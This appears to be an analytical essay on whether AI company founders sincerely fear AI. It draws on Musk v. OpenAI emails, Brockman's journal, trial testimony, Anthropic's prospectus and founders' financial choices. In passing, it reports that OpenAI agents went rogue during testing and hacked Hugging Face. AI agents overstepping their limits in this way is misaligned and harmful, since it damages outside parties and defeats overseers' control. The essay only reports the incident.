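A stake in an AI company gives its founder a reason to believe that AGI is near and powerful, since the company is worth more if it is. In Axios' *AI's doom or boom*, the editor Scott Rosenberg writes that the industry's optimists and doomers share a belief in AI's gigantic power, which he calls "a self-serving view" because it puts their work at the centre of the universe. But a stake also gives a founder a reason to believe that the company's own product is safe, since few people want to think that their life's work will kill their children.

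These two pressures have opposite effects on fear. Suppose a founder initially sees a 40% chance of AGI within twenty years and a 25% chance that it would cause catastrophe. The overall chance of catastrophe is 10% (0.40 × 0.25). After some years of running a company, the founder raises the first estimate to 80% and lowers the second to 15%. The overall chance is now 12%, so the founder is more afraid. If the second estimate had fallen to 10%, the overall chance would be 8%, and the founder would be less afraid. The founder's stake would push the estimates in these directions in both cases, but the effect on fear depends on how far each one moves.

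So a founder's overall level of fear is weak evidence about self-persuasion, and it is better to consider the two estimates separately. Founders' stake inclines them to believe that AGI is two years away and to doubt that their own models might cause a catastrophe, so their warnings about their own models deserve more weight.

A founder loses nothing by believing that rivals' AI is dangerous. In July 2026, according to Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’*, Altman criticised other AI leaders for warning of danger and then called some other companies' visions of the future "quite terrifying". The case for a careful lab is strongest when the danger is serious but solvable, so the leaders of Anthropic, which is known for caution, would find it most convenient to believe that the problem is hard and that they are on course to solve it.

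Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and writing that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A colleague, Samuel Marks, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Senior people usually have larger stakes in the company, so if stakes mainly reassured people, they should be less concerned. But they also tend to have joined earlier, when the company attracted mostly people who were already worried, and they may know more about unreleased models. Marks's observation is therefore evidence against a strong calming effect, but it doesn't rule out a weak one.

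### Altman from 2015 to 2026

In early 2015 Altman thought superhuman AI was a grave threat but probably decades away. In a September 2024 essay, he wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*). The essay did not mention extinction, and the only downside it specified was disruption to jobs. In November 2023 he had said that he did not think everyone would go extinct and that the world was heading for its best era ever. Altman had come to see AGI as both nearer and safer, as we would expect if his growing stake had influenced his beliefs.

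His shorter forecast is not very suspicious, because people who owned no part of an AI company had also begun to expect AGI sooner. His greater confidence about safety is harder to explain as a response to AI progress, since many researchers who watched the same progress grew more worried.

Sam Altman's tone changed abruptly. Fortune (2023) collected some of his remarks from that year, when ChatGPT had already made OpenAI famous. He said the bad case was "lights-out for all of us", although he was more worried about accidental misuse in the short term. In June he said he lost sleep over the hypothetical idea that launching ChatGPT had already done something really bad. Five months later he was predicting the best world ever. His stake was large throughout, so it doesn't explain why his tone changed in those months.

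Altman has since gone back and forth about AI's risks. In June 2025 he published "The Gentle Singularity", which argued that AI would transform the world gradually and that each improvement would soon seem routine. The next month he told the podcaster Theo Von, "No one knows what happens next" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*). In late July 2026 he expected superintelligence to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world" (Fortune, 2026). In August, according to TechRadar, he disagreed with people so nervous about the risks that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety".

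On 3 September 2026 Altman sounded different again. He said in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) that the next models would be "sobering for everybody" and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He expected that companies like his would have to slow their releases while their controls caught up. OpenAI was facing scrutiny at the time because a swarm of its agents had gone rogue during testing and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

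The breach alone can't explain Altman's change of tone, because Fortune's article on his cheerful July remarks already discussed it. Newer models might explain it. If unreleased models had alarmed Altman, they should also have alarmed colleagues who saw them. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that within days OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also described growing dangers and said he hoped the industry would slow down. But the two men could also have agreed on a more sober message for a public that was losing patience with OpenAI. Altman may not have changed his mind at all, since he could expect superintelligence to be wonderful in the end and still find the next model frightening. Self-persuasion is the least likely explanation for this shift, because his interest in OpenAI's success did not reverse in six weeks.

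### Amodei from 2024 to 2026

Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace" in October 2024. He wrote the essay, which is about 14,000 words long, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer", and it describes how good life could become if AI goes well. He seems to have changed his subject more than his opinion, since he had for some time been both worried about AI's risks and optimistic about its benefits. Early that year, Axios quoted his 10% to 25% estimate of the risk together with his expectation that otherwise "it'll go not just fine, it'll go really, really great". He expanded on that expectation in the essay, where he also wrote that most people underestimate how bad the risks could be.

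He returned to the danger in his 2026 essays. In January he published "The Adolescence of Technology", about the risks of powerful AI, and in November, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", he announced a delay in training Anthropic's next model. Between the two essays, TechRadar noted, he warned that the company's latest model, Mythos, could be a risk to the financial sector and to infrastructure.

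Amodei sounded no calmer about Anthropic's models in 2026 than in 2024, although the company's value had grown enormously. That counts against the idea that a larger stake makes founders calmer about their own models. But the debating study suggests that people move towards whatever position they argue, and Amodei has argued for years that AI is dangerous and needs careful builders. Making that argument could have left him more afraid, just as arguing a different position might have left Altman less afraid.

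Self-persuasion can account for both men so easily that it is hard to refute. It becomes testable only if it specifies what each founder has been arguing for. Altman spent much of 2026 arguing for spreading superintelligence widely, and Amodei for caution, so self-persuasion predicts that their views would drift apart, as they had by that summer. Altman's remarks in September brought him closer to Amodei again, and new evidence or a new audience explains that change better than self-persuasion does.

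### What could tell the readings apart

| Change | If new evidence caused it | If a new audience caused it | If self-persuasion caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman becomes sunnier, late 2023 to 2024 | Chatbots mostly did what users asked | Investors and officials now mattered more than worried bloggers | Years of defending OpenAI's products made them seem safer |
| Altman becomes more sober, September 2026 | Unreleased models alarmed him | Critics expected contrition after the breach | Unlikely, since his stake had not changed |
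| Amodei writes about benefits, October 2024 | There is little sign of any | He wanted to reach people who thought him a doomer | Making the case for Anthropic made a good outcome seem likelier |
| Amodei writes about dangers, 2026 | Models such as Mythos could do more damage | Politicians and the public had become readier to listen | Years of warning made the danger seem greater |

If evidence reassured Altman in 2023, he should be able to say what it was, and it should also have reassured researchers at other companies and universities. ChatGPT's good behaviour is an obvious candidate, but it is weak evidence about a machine much smarter than people, which is what he feared in 2015. If he was instead adjusting to his audience, his message should vary between audiences in the same month and change soon after his incentives do. The contrast between his June 2025 essay and his conversation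 with Von a few weeks later is a small sign that he was adjusting, although an interviewer who asks about fears will hear more about them.

Founders who had persuaded themselves should go on believing for some time after the business reason disappeared, since the debaters kept most of their new beliefs overnight, even after taking part in at least one unrelated debate. Regular, dated numerical forecasts would show this much better than speeches. If Amodei gave the same 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe before and after "Machines of Loving Grace", the essay changed only what he emphasised. If his estimate fell as Anthropic raised money and no new safety results came out, self-persuasion would be a better explanation.

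The motorcycle experiments suggest a more direct test. Someone could ask a founder to estimate the risk from the company's own models, write out the best reasons to think the estimate is wrong, and then estimate again. A large change would suggest that the founder had been neglecting those reasons, and its direction would show whether the neglect had raised or lowered the first estimate.

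## Do founders say the same thing in private and under oath?

Comparing what founders say in public with what they tell each other is one way to check whether they are only pretending to fear AI, since they would have little reason to pretend to each other. It can't show whether they have talked themselves into that fear, because they would then sound afraid in private too.

### A test from the stock market

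Economists have used the same idea to study stock analysts, who tend to be too positive when they recommend shares. The analysts may be honestly over-optimistic, or they may want small investors to buy and the companies' managers to stay friendly. *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2014) separated these explanations by comparing an analyst's recommendation of a company with the same analyst's forecast of its earnings. Small investors mostly follow the recommendations, while professionals pay more attention to the forecasts. An honest optimist should therefore be too positive in both, but a strategic analyst should be more positive in the recommendation than in the forecast.

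Suppose investors expect a company to earn $2.00 a share, and two analysts recommend buying it. One forecasts earnings of $2.20, and so seems to believe their own advice. The other forecasts $1.90, and so is recommending a company they expect to disappoint investors.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that strategic distortion was common and was associated with signs of a conflict between analysts' interests and investors'. Employers may even reward it. Xing and Li (2019) found in *The cost of speaking in two tongues* that analysts who distorted strategically made less accurate forecasts but were more likely to keep their jobs.

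For AI founders, the equivalent is to compare public warnings with private remarks.

| In public | In private | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid | Afraid | The fear is real, or the private listener also rewards it |
| Afraid | Unworried | The warning is a pretence |
| Calm | Afraid | The founder is playing down the danger |
| Calm | Unworried | The founder isn't afraid |

The test can refute only the cynical version of the hype explanation. In Serazio's version the speakers are honest, so they would sound afraid in private and under oath as well as in public.

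The strength of a private statement as evidence also depends on who receives it. Suppose that 60% of founders who fear catastrophe would say so in an email to a colleague, and that only 20% of those who don't fear it would claim to. Such an email has a likelihood ratio of 3, and should raise an observer's confidence that the founder is afraid from 50% to 75%. But if the colleague is a billionaire who fears catastrophe and whose money the founder wants, perhaps half of the unafraid founders would claim to be afraid. The ratio then falls to 1.2, and the observer's confidence rises only to about 55%.

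### What OpenAI's founders told each other

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, who co-founded OpenAI and is its president. The lawsuit made many of their emails public, and OpenAI published more in 2024 to defend itself. Habryka's *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* (2024) puts both sets in order.

On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk he had been thinking a lot about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". He then suggested building it before Google did. Someone who saw AI only as a business opportunity would have had no reason to wonder about stopping it, and Altman had written much the same about the danger on his blog three months earlier. But Musk had been comparing AI to a demon since the previous autumn and had pledged $10 million for research on the risks, so anyone seeking his support had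 good reason to mention the danger, whether or not they feared it.

Musk's emails are better evidence, because he was giving money, not asking for it. In February 2016 Brockman asked him how much OpenAI should pay researchers. Musk told him to do whatever it took, and added that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He wrote that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". His fear was making him offer to spend more, though he may also simply have hated losing. Three days earlier he had guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, but added that it is better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them.

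In 2017 the founders agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to raise enough money, then fell out over who would control it. Musk wanted at least half the shares and initial control. He expected his influence to shrink to about a quarter as the board grew, perhaps to sixteen members if the board really ended up "deciding the fate of the world". On 20 September Sutskever wrote, for himself and Brockman, that this plan left Musk a path to absolute power over AGI. He said they all feared that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could create one. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

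Sutskever's message would have been a strange way to bargain for control, even though a warning about dictatorship is useful to anyone who wants more votes in an ordinary company. He said that he and Brockman would give up shares and personal control to keep working with Musk. He also admitted that they had raised the problem late because they had let the prospect of financial return drive their decisions. He compared this to the mistake AI experts make when they dismiss safety because "they don't really believe that they'll build AGI". Sutskever was in effect giving the common-cause explanation, since he thought that people who really expected AGI would worry about it.

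In the same message Sutskever asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" He complained that Altman's stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. Two of Altman's co-founders could not tell what he wanted after working with him for nearly two years, so outsiders with a few dozen of his emails are unlikely to do much better. Sutskever also credited Altman with standing his ground over the long-term control of AGI when Sutskever and Brockman had been ready to ignore it.

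The fear in these emails is mostly about who will own AGI, and much less about AGI killing everyone. There are exceptions. For example, OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes notes of a September 2017 call in which Sutskever suggested that the new company's mission could be to "minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI", where "ex risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction. The emails are therefore strong evidence that the founders privately believed in AGI's power, and somewhat weaker evidence that they feared extinction.

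The people writing these emails also needed to keep each other's spirits up. On the day OpenAI launched, Musk told the new team that bigger organisations outgunned them by a ridiculous margin, "but we have right on our side". If preparing to argue a case makes people more convinced of it, co-founders who spend years making the same case to recruits and one another will probably strengthen each other's beliefs. Their agreement in private makes deliberate deception less likely, but they may have reached it by persuading each other.

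### Recruits, regulators and rivals

In several emails, the founders discussed how their public statements could help them. In January 2016 someone sent Musk the Slate Star Codex post that attacked OpenAI's plan to spread AI widely. Sutskever agreed with the post's main worry, that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything could help someone unscrupulous build the unsafe kind. He thought OpenAI should become less open as AI drew nearer. In the meantime, he wrote, sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

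This comes close to saying one thing in private and another in public, but about openness rather than danger. In private, Sutskever was more worried about dangerous AI than OpenAI's public enthusiasm for sharing suggested, which is the opposite of what the hype explanation predicts. The founders were also willing to make some of this public. In March, when a Wired fact-checker asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, Brockman drafted a reply that said it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately but did not mention recruitment.

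In June 2015 Altman was planning a public letter about regulating AI, and he suggested to Musk that they wait to release it until their lab had got going. He would then release it, saying roughly that "now that we are doing this", he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. He suspected that more people would support the letter by then. A sincere campaigner would also choose a good moment, but Altman's message would have given readers the impression that the lab had prompted his thoughts on regulation, when he had published a list of proposed rules months earlier. He seems to have really held the view and been managing how he presented it.

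The founders evidently did not think that warning of danger was the best way to attract people. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent, and that the opening was the part everyone would read. Each then drafted an opening about benefiting humanity without having to make money and about spreading AI's power widely. Neither draft mentioned extinction, though the finished announcement did say that AI could damage society.

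In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI could really happen within ten years, and that those people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. This is direct evidence that belief in near-term AGI helped OpenAI raise money. Brockman did not report that anyone had invested because AGI frightened them. If investors respond more to AGI's nearness than to its danger, founders have a stronger motive to exaggerate how soon it will arrive than how dangerous it is.

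In the same email Brockman wrote that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground". He thought the company should keep it by trying its best to remain a non-profit and by putting more effort into safety than the "fig leaf" Musk had noticed elsewhere. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he added. He seems to have thought that working on safety was necessary for survival and also good for OpenAI's reputation, so this is probably the clearest case in the emails of a warning that was both sincere and useful. But he was trying to persuade Musk, who cared about both safety and reputation and had threatened earlier that day to withdraw almost completely from OpenAI. In the call notes from the previous September, Musk had said it was "absolutely vital" not to lose the moral high ground.

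The email that looks worst for Altman is one he sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a passage reproduced in Willison (2026), Altman said he wanted to give away a language model about as capable as GPT-3, and small enough to run on an ordinary computer, before a rival such as Stability did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models, and wrote that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded".

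Altman's plan makes more sense as ordinary business than as a safety measure. A founder who believed that only careful labs should build AGI might want fewer competitors, but that reading is strained here because the public would have got a model of roughly the same power either way, and Altman gave the board no safety reason for preferring that it come from OpenAI. The plan also exposes a weakness in the common-cause explanation, which can excuse nearly any attack on a rival if the attacker sincerely believes his own lab is the safest. The passage shows that Altman was willing to give the public a model in order to deprive competitors of money, but it is not evidence that he had stopped fearing AGI.

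### Brockman's journal

A private journal should be better evidence than an email, because its writer has nobody to impress. Brockman had kept one since 2010. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him in court what audience he wrote it for, he replied, "Myself", according to Cohen's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*.

In 2017 Brockman wrote privately, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" When Musk's lawyer read him the line in May 2026, Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Newsday (2026) reported that he had put none of his own money into the company. He told the court that the line was the "expression of a frustration, not a plan" (*OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company’s For-Profit Pivot*). He had been more forthcoming in an earlier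 deposition (sworn questioning before a trial). Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026) summarises his answer as an admission that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation, but that "it definitely mattered".

Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, already wanted to be very rich before OpenAI had a for-profit arm. The hype explanation requires founders to have a motive of this kind, and this is good evidence that one of them did. But a person can want a billion dollars and also fear AGI, and nothing in the line suggests that Brockman thought the danger was invented.

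Brockman also wondered about Musk in the journal. In November 2017 he made notes on a conversation with Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison to OpenAI, about where a non-profit could find billions of dollars. Musk was not going to risk his own money or give up on Mars. If Musk really thought AGI would come first and "change everything", Brockman wrote, "then why not?" Outsiders ask the same question about founders. Musk's partial answer was that OpenAI had little chance against Google whatever he spent, but he also preferred to pursue AGI inside Tesla, where he would have been in charge.

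The public has seen only a fraction of the journal's hundreds of pages, and lawyers chose most of it. OpenAI complained that Musk's side had taken phrases out of context. For example, Musk's lawyers quoted Musk in a filing as insisting that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". The full notes show that he was asking how to turn the non-profit into some kind of company that would still be essentially philanthropic. OpenAI chose its longer extracts to help its own case. Before the trial, the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, thought Brockman's musings could be read in several ways, some perhaps innocent and one supporting Musk's claim of fraud (Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026)).

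Musk accused his co-founders of deceiving him about OpenAI's purpose, so his lawyers had good reason to quote any line in which Brockman or Altman called the danger a story for recruits. They had Brockman's journal and years of emails to search, and the passages they made famous are about money, control and honesty towards Musk. This is moderately good evidence that the founders did not treat the danger as a joke among themselves, but it is not conclusive, because people can avoid writing things down. In December 2018 Altman offered to discuss fundraising and hardware with Musk but said he would "prefer not to put either of those in email".

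### Under oath

The trial ran for three weeks in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Witnesses could be prosecuted for lying, which should make their testimony more reliable than statements in an interview. But perjury is hard to prove when the lie is about a feeling. To show that a witness lied about being frightened of AI, a prosecutor would need something like a diary entry that contradicts him.

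Under oath, people are more likely to tell the truth about facts that someone can check. In an email asking for donations, Brockman wrote that he was giving $100,000 to OpenAI himself. He admitted in his deposition that he never gave it, and said he did not believe that Altman had given the $10 million mentioned in the same email. The email was private and still misled its readers, so what founders tell potential donors in private may be no more candid than what they tell the public.

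Musk testified that he had "extreme concerns" about AI, and that it would be smarter than any human as soon as the following year. He had feared from the beginning that it would be a "double-edged sword", according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. He had used the same image in April 2016, when an aide asked for his response to a New York Times reporter. Musk has been consistent for more than a decade in public, in private and under oath, though in court he had a reason to be, since his case depended on having founded a charity for the public good. Gonzalez Rogers pointed out to the lawyers that "despite these risks" Musk was creating a company in exactly the same field.

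Altman testified that he and his co-founders started OpenAI partly because they "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). His emails are partly consistent with this. In June 2015 he told Musk that he wanted AGI for "individual empowerment", since spreading it widely seemed the safest future. In the same email he proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people decide how to use it when the right course was not obvious: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Altman himself. This plan avoided control by one person, but few people would say it distributed control widely.

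The lawyers had little chance to test whether the founders believed their own warnings. Before the jurors came in, Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", and she did not want them sidetracked.

The verdict also leaves open whether Altman and Musk were sincere about their motives, because it decided only whether Musk had sued in time. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-member advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted the finding and dismissed the claims. Fortune (2026) notes that the time limit was three years and that the jury did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint. DW reported that the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, but she was referring to evidence about when Musk sued.

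### What Anthropic's staff say they hear

No comparable collection of Anthropic's private emails is available, but some of its researchers have described what their colleagues say in private. When Coxon resigned in September 2026, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but "I hear the same people express fear privately". Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, and Marks agreed that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, possibly in the next few years. Axios, which collected the three statements, added that dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI had sounded increasingly "spooked" in conversations over several months.

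If Coxon is right, executives play down in public the fears they express in private. That would make sense for a company that wants to reassure customers and keep regulators calm, but it is hard to reconcile with the hype explanation, in which executives exaggerate the danger to sell AI.

The three statements are not independent, though, since the men worked for the same company and two of them were responding to the first. They are also public claims about private conversations that nobody else can check. Coxon had the least reason to flatter Anthropic, because he was leaving it and accusing it of recklessness, but he had a reason to stress how frightened his former colleagues were, since he wanted people to act. Hubinger and Marks still worked there, and a critic could say they were advertising their employer's seriousness.

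Executives may also have a motive to express fear in private. An executive who tells a safety researcher over lunch that the next model frightens him is talking to someone the company wants to keep. If researchers stay because they think their bosses share their fears, expressing fear helps the company keep them. Conversations between executives with no researcher present would be better evidence, but Coxon did not say how many of those he had heard.

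Marks's remark that concern generally rises with seniority makes an organised deception less plausible. If a company's leaders were faking fear to motivate junior staff, senior employees would know it was fake, and worry should fall with seniority. But Marks gave no figures, and senior staff might be better at feigning concern. His remark also doesn't rule out self-persuasion, because senior people have usually spent longer making the company's case. An anonymous survey that asked employees at every level for a probability of catastrophe would be better evidence than even many such impressions.

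### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, or about 28%. SpaceX, which now owns Musk's xAI, had devoted 38 pages out of more than 250 to risk factors. Anthropic warned that AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and that its models might improve too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place.

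These passages show that the company told the public and investors the same story. Under the two-audiences test, this is only weak evidence of sincerity, because securities law makes such consistency almost compulsory.

The length of Anthropic's risk disclosure is weak evidence that its founders fear catastrophe. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compared the number of words that technology companies devoted to risk in their filings. Anthropic used 69,800 and Meta 15,600, but Quantinuum came second with 50,400, and it makes quantum computers, which few people consider a threat to humanity. Lawyers for a company with a new technology and an uncertain business apparently write long lists of everything that could go wrong. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, found that Anthropic's list includes the Pentagon and Amodei's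 own reputation as well as existential risk.

Shareholders seldom sue a company for overstating a danger, so the prospectus is a poor test of whether a founder is inventing risks. It would be a better test of claims about profits or about when AGI will arrive.

The warnings are also narrower in subject than the founders' speeches. Anthropic wrote that rapid progress could lead to safety incidents, regulation and damage to its reputation, which "could adversely affect our business". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company said little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for the public. Such a prospectus would reveal more about the founders' beliefs if it had to include their estimates of the probability of catastrophe, because "could" is consistent with both Hubinger's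 estimate of more than 10% and a probability of one in a billion.

The founders' letter in the prospectus is gentler than the risk factors and closer to the founders' own voice. They wrote that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", and that they had founded Anthropic largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. If they had thought fear would help sell shares, the letter was the obvious place to use it, but they left the most frightening language to the risk factors, where lawyers expect such warnings.

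An OpenAI prospectus would be a useful comparison, because Altman sounded much more cheerful than Amodei for most of 2026. If it describes the danger of extinction in nearly the same words as Anthropic's prospectus, lawyers probably influenced the wording more than either man's fear did.

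## Do founders and staff act as if they believed the warnings?

People mostly decide for themselves what to do with their own money, whereas lawyers and press officers shape their prospectuses and speeches. Two studies of other industries used these financial decisions to infer businesspeople's beliefs, and both found more honest error than deceit.

### Share options and second homes

*CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2004) studied the chief executives of 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. Many held options to buy their company's shares at a fixed price, usually for up to ten years. Executives can't sell these options, and their jobs already depend on the same company. A cautious executive should therefore use the options once they are well in profit and invest the money elsewhere.

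Malmendier and Tate set the threshold at a 67% gain in the fifth year. An option to buy at $30 passes that threshold when the shares reach about $50. Of 113 executives whose options passed it at least twice, 58 habitually kept them anyway. Of 661 executives, 85 met a more conservative test by keeping an option until the last year of its life.

After considering other explanations, including tax, a taste for risk and procrastination, Malmendier and Tate concluded that these executives sincerely overrated what their companies would achieve under their leadership. If the executives had been acting on good news that the market lacked, waiting should have been profitable, but those who held on past the threshold beat the S&P 500 share index only about 46% of the time. It also seems unlikely that they were trying to signal confidence to investors, because the financial press generally gave little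 attention to when executives used their options.

In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) asked whether people who turned mortgages into securities knew a housing crash was coming. They took 400 mid-level managers, mostly from the big banks and lenders, from the registration list of a 2006 industry conference and used public records to trace the homes they had owned. For comparison, they also traced the homes of 400 share analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. A manager who foresaw the crash should have sold a home, or at least not bought another.

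The managers did the opposite. In 2005 they sold 2.4 homes for every 100 homeowners, while the analysts sold 4.4 and the lawyers 6.0. For every 100 homeowners, 12.1 managers bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one, against 7.0 analysts and 8.2 lawyers. In 2004 and 2005 the gap between managers and analysts was about four times as large in Southern California, which had an especially severe boom and bust, as around New York. The managers' homes also performed worse as investments than the analysts' or the lawyers'.

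Rising pay may explain some of the buying. But the managers sold many of these homes during the crash, which suggests they had expected the boom to last. Cheng and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had bet against housing in some other way. They concluded that the managers had not generally known a crash was coming, so bad incentives alone could not explain the crisis. They added that bad incentives may have distorted the managers' beliefs, in which case the managers had persuaded themselves.

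### What a founder could do with the same knowledge

Holding shares is evidence that a founder believes in the company's future, but it is almost no evidence of whether the founder fears catastrophe. A banker who foresaw the housing crash could avoid losing money by selling a house, but selling shares wouldn't protect a founder from human extinction. Brockman's stake of almost $30 billion in OpenAI is what we would expect of someone who believes in AGI's power, whether or not he worries about it. Cheng and colleagues preferred houses to company shares as evidence partly because employees may keep their employer's shares out of loyalty.

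Founders' private habits may reveal more about what they believe. iFeng's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the technology news site The Information, describes several of Amodei's. At OpenAI he wrote memos on a computer with no Wi-Fi or outside network connection, then printed them for colleagues. He made much of his team's code private and closed many of its chat channels to other staff. Before OpenAI began training GPT-3, his safety team worried that the model might reach AGI, which delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by several months.

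Someone faking fear to attract investors would be unlikely to let it delay a billion dollars. The delay mostly hurt OpenAI, and Amodei presumably made himself unpopular with colleagues who wanted the money. Self-interest could also explain his behavior if secrecy and safety reviews gave his team more power within the company. The story also depends on what people remember years later, and an isolated computer protects against theft as well as catastrophe.

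Amodei's behaviour at Anthropic is harder to interpret. iFeng recounts a private meeting in 2026 at which a board member suggested a campaign about AI's benefits, such as new drugs, to improve public opinion of it. Amodei immediately refused, saying that this time the issue was more existential. One investor said he was more like a religious leader than a chief executive. That summer, Anthropic ran a television advertisement during the World Cup that opened with gloomy images, including a row of gravestones. Amodei may have annoyed his investors because he was afraid, but his company also used that fear in its advertising.

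### What employees have given up

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, quit in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around AGI. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. In May, after journalists exposed these terms, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's earned shares, so he kept his.

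His refusal is still strong evidence, because he made it when he expected to lose the money. He has since become well known as the head of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, but few people would have risked most of their savings on the chance of that. He may have distrusted OpenAI's leaders for reasons that had little to do with extinction, but someone who wasn't worried about AGI would have had much less reason to want the freedom to criticise them.

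Coxon resigned from Anthropic about ten weeks before it went public. According to *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he had previously spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Employees usually earn their shares over several years, so someone who leaves soon after joining gives up most of their promised shares. Coxon's warning made him famous, which would be an excellent start for anyone who wanted a career in campaigning. It also brought attacks, including claims that he was a Democratic operative, for which Marcus found no real evidence.

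Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, sees good reason to believe that some people at these companies mean what they say. He also thinks a decade of such warnings has made the companies richer, because venture capitalists put in billions more each time someone predicts the end of humanity.

Employees also make a choice when they change companies or refuse to. Huxiu's *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026) reports that 44 people have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and only nine the other way. When Meta was offering AI researchers enormous sums, Anthropic lost just two people. Those who turned the money down may have cared about safety, but their Anthropic shares may well have been worth more than Meta's offer, since the company's revenue rose from an annual rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $60 billion by September 2026. Their decision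 to stay therefore doesn't show which motive they had.

### Charity and safety research

Amodei wrote in "The Adolescence of Technology" that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In 2024, Altman signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to donate at least half of theirs. Keeping these pledges would leave the founders and their heirs with less money, but nobody can force them to do so.

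Such pledges are evidence against greed, although a founder with $10 billion who gives away 80% still has $2 billion. They are not evidence that founders fear AI, because a founder who wants to give away as much as possible has as much reason to raise the company's value as one who wants to keep everything. If exaggerating the danger attracted investors, a generous founder could be tempted to do it to have more to give to charity.

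Spending on safety research is more closely connected to the danger. It costs shareholders money, since the same researchers and chips could be improving products. But safety research can also help attract staff. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which then usually take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It may well make the industry safer, but a company with no fear of extinction would still want those recruits.

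Safety research would reveal the most about whether founders and staff believe the warnings if it had no commercial use or gave customers a reason to buy less. A company's total safety budget combines such research with the ordinary work of making a model do what its users ask.

### Delayed models and a lost contract

In 2022, Anthropic kept its first version of Claude for safety research instead of launching it, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic's shareholders, including its founders, may have lost the chance to own the first hugely popular chatbot, a loss that looks enormous now. How strongly the decision suggests sincerity depends on how much Anthropic's leaders expected to lose, and few people foresaw how popular ChatGPT would be. Anthropic was also barely a year old and may not have been ready to serve many customers.

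The cost of Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon was easier to foresee. Anthropic wanted a written promise that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk. According to Huxiu, Anthropic gave up a $200 million contract rather than drop the demand. The contract was a small part of its revenue, but the label could have driven away other customers. Anthropic's leaders were evidently willing to lose money for a principle, but someone could oppose surveillance and autonomous weapons without thinking that AI will kill everyone.

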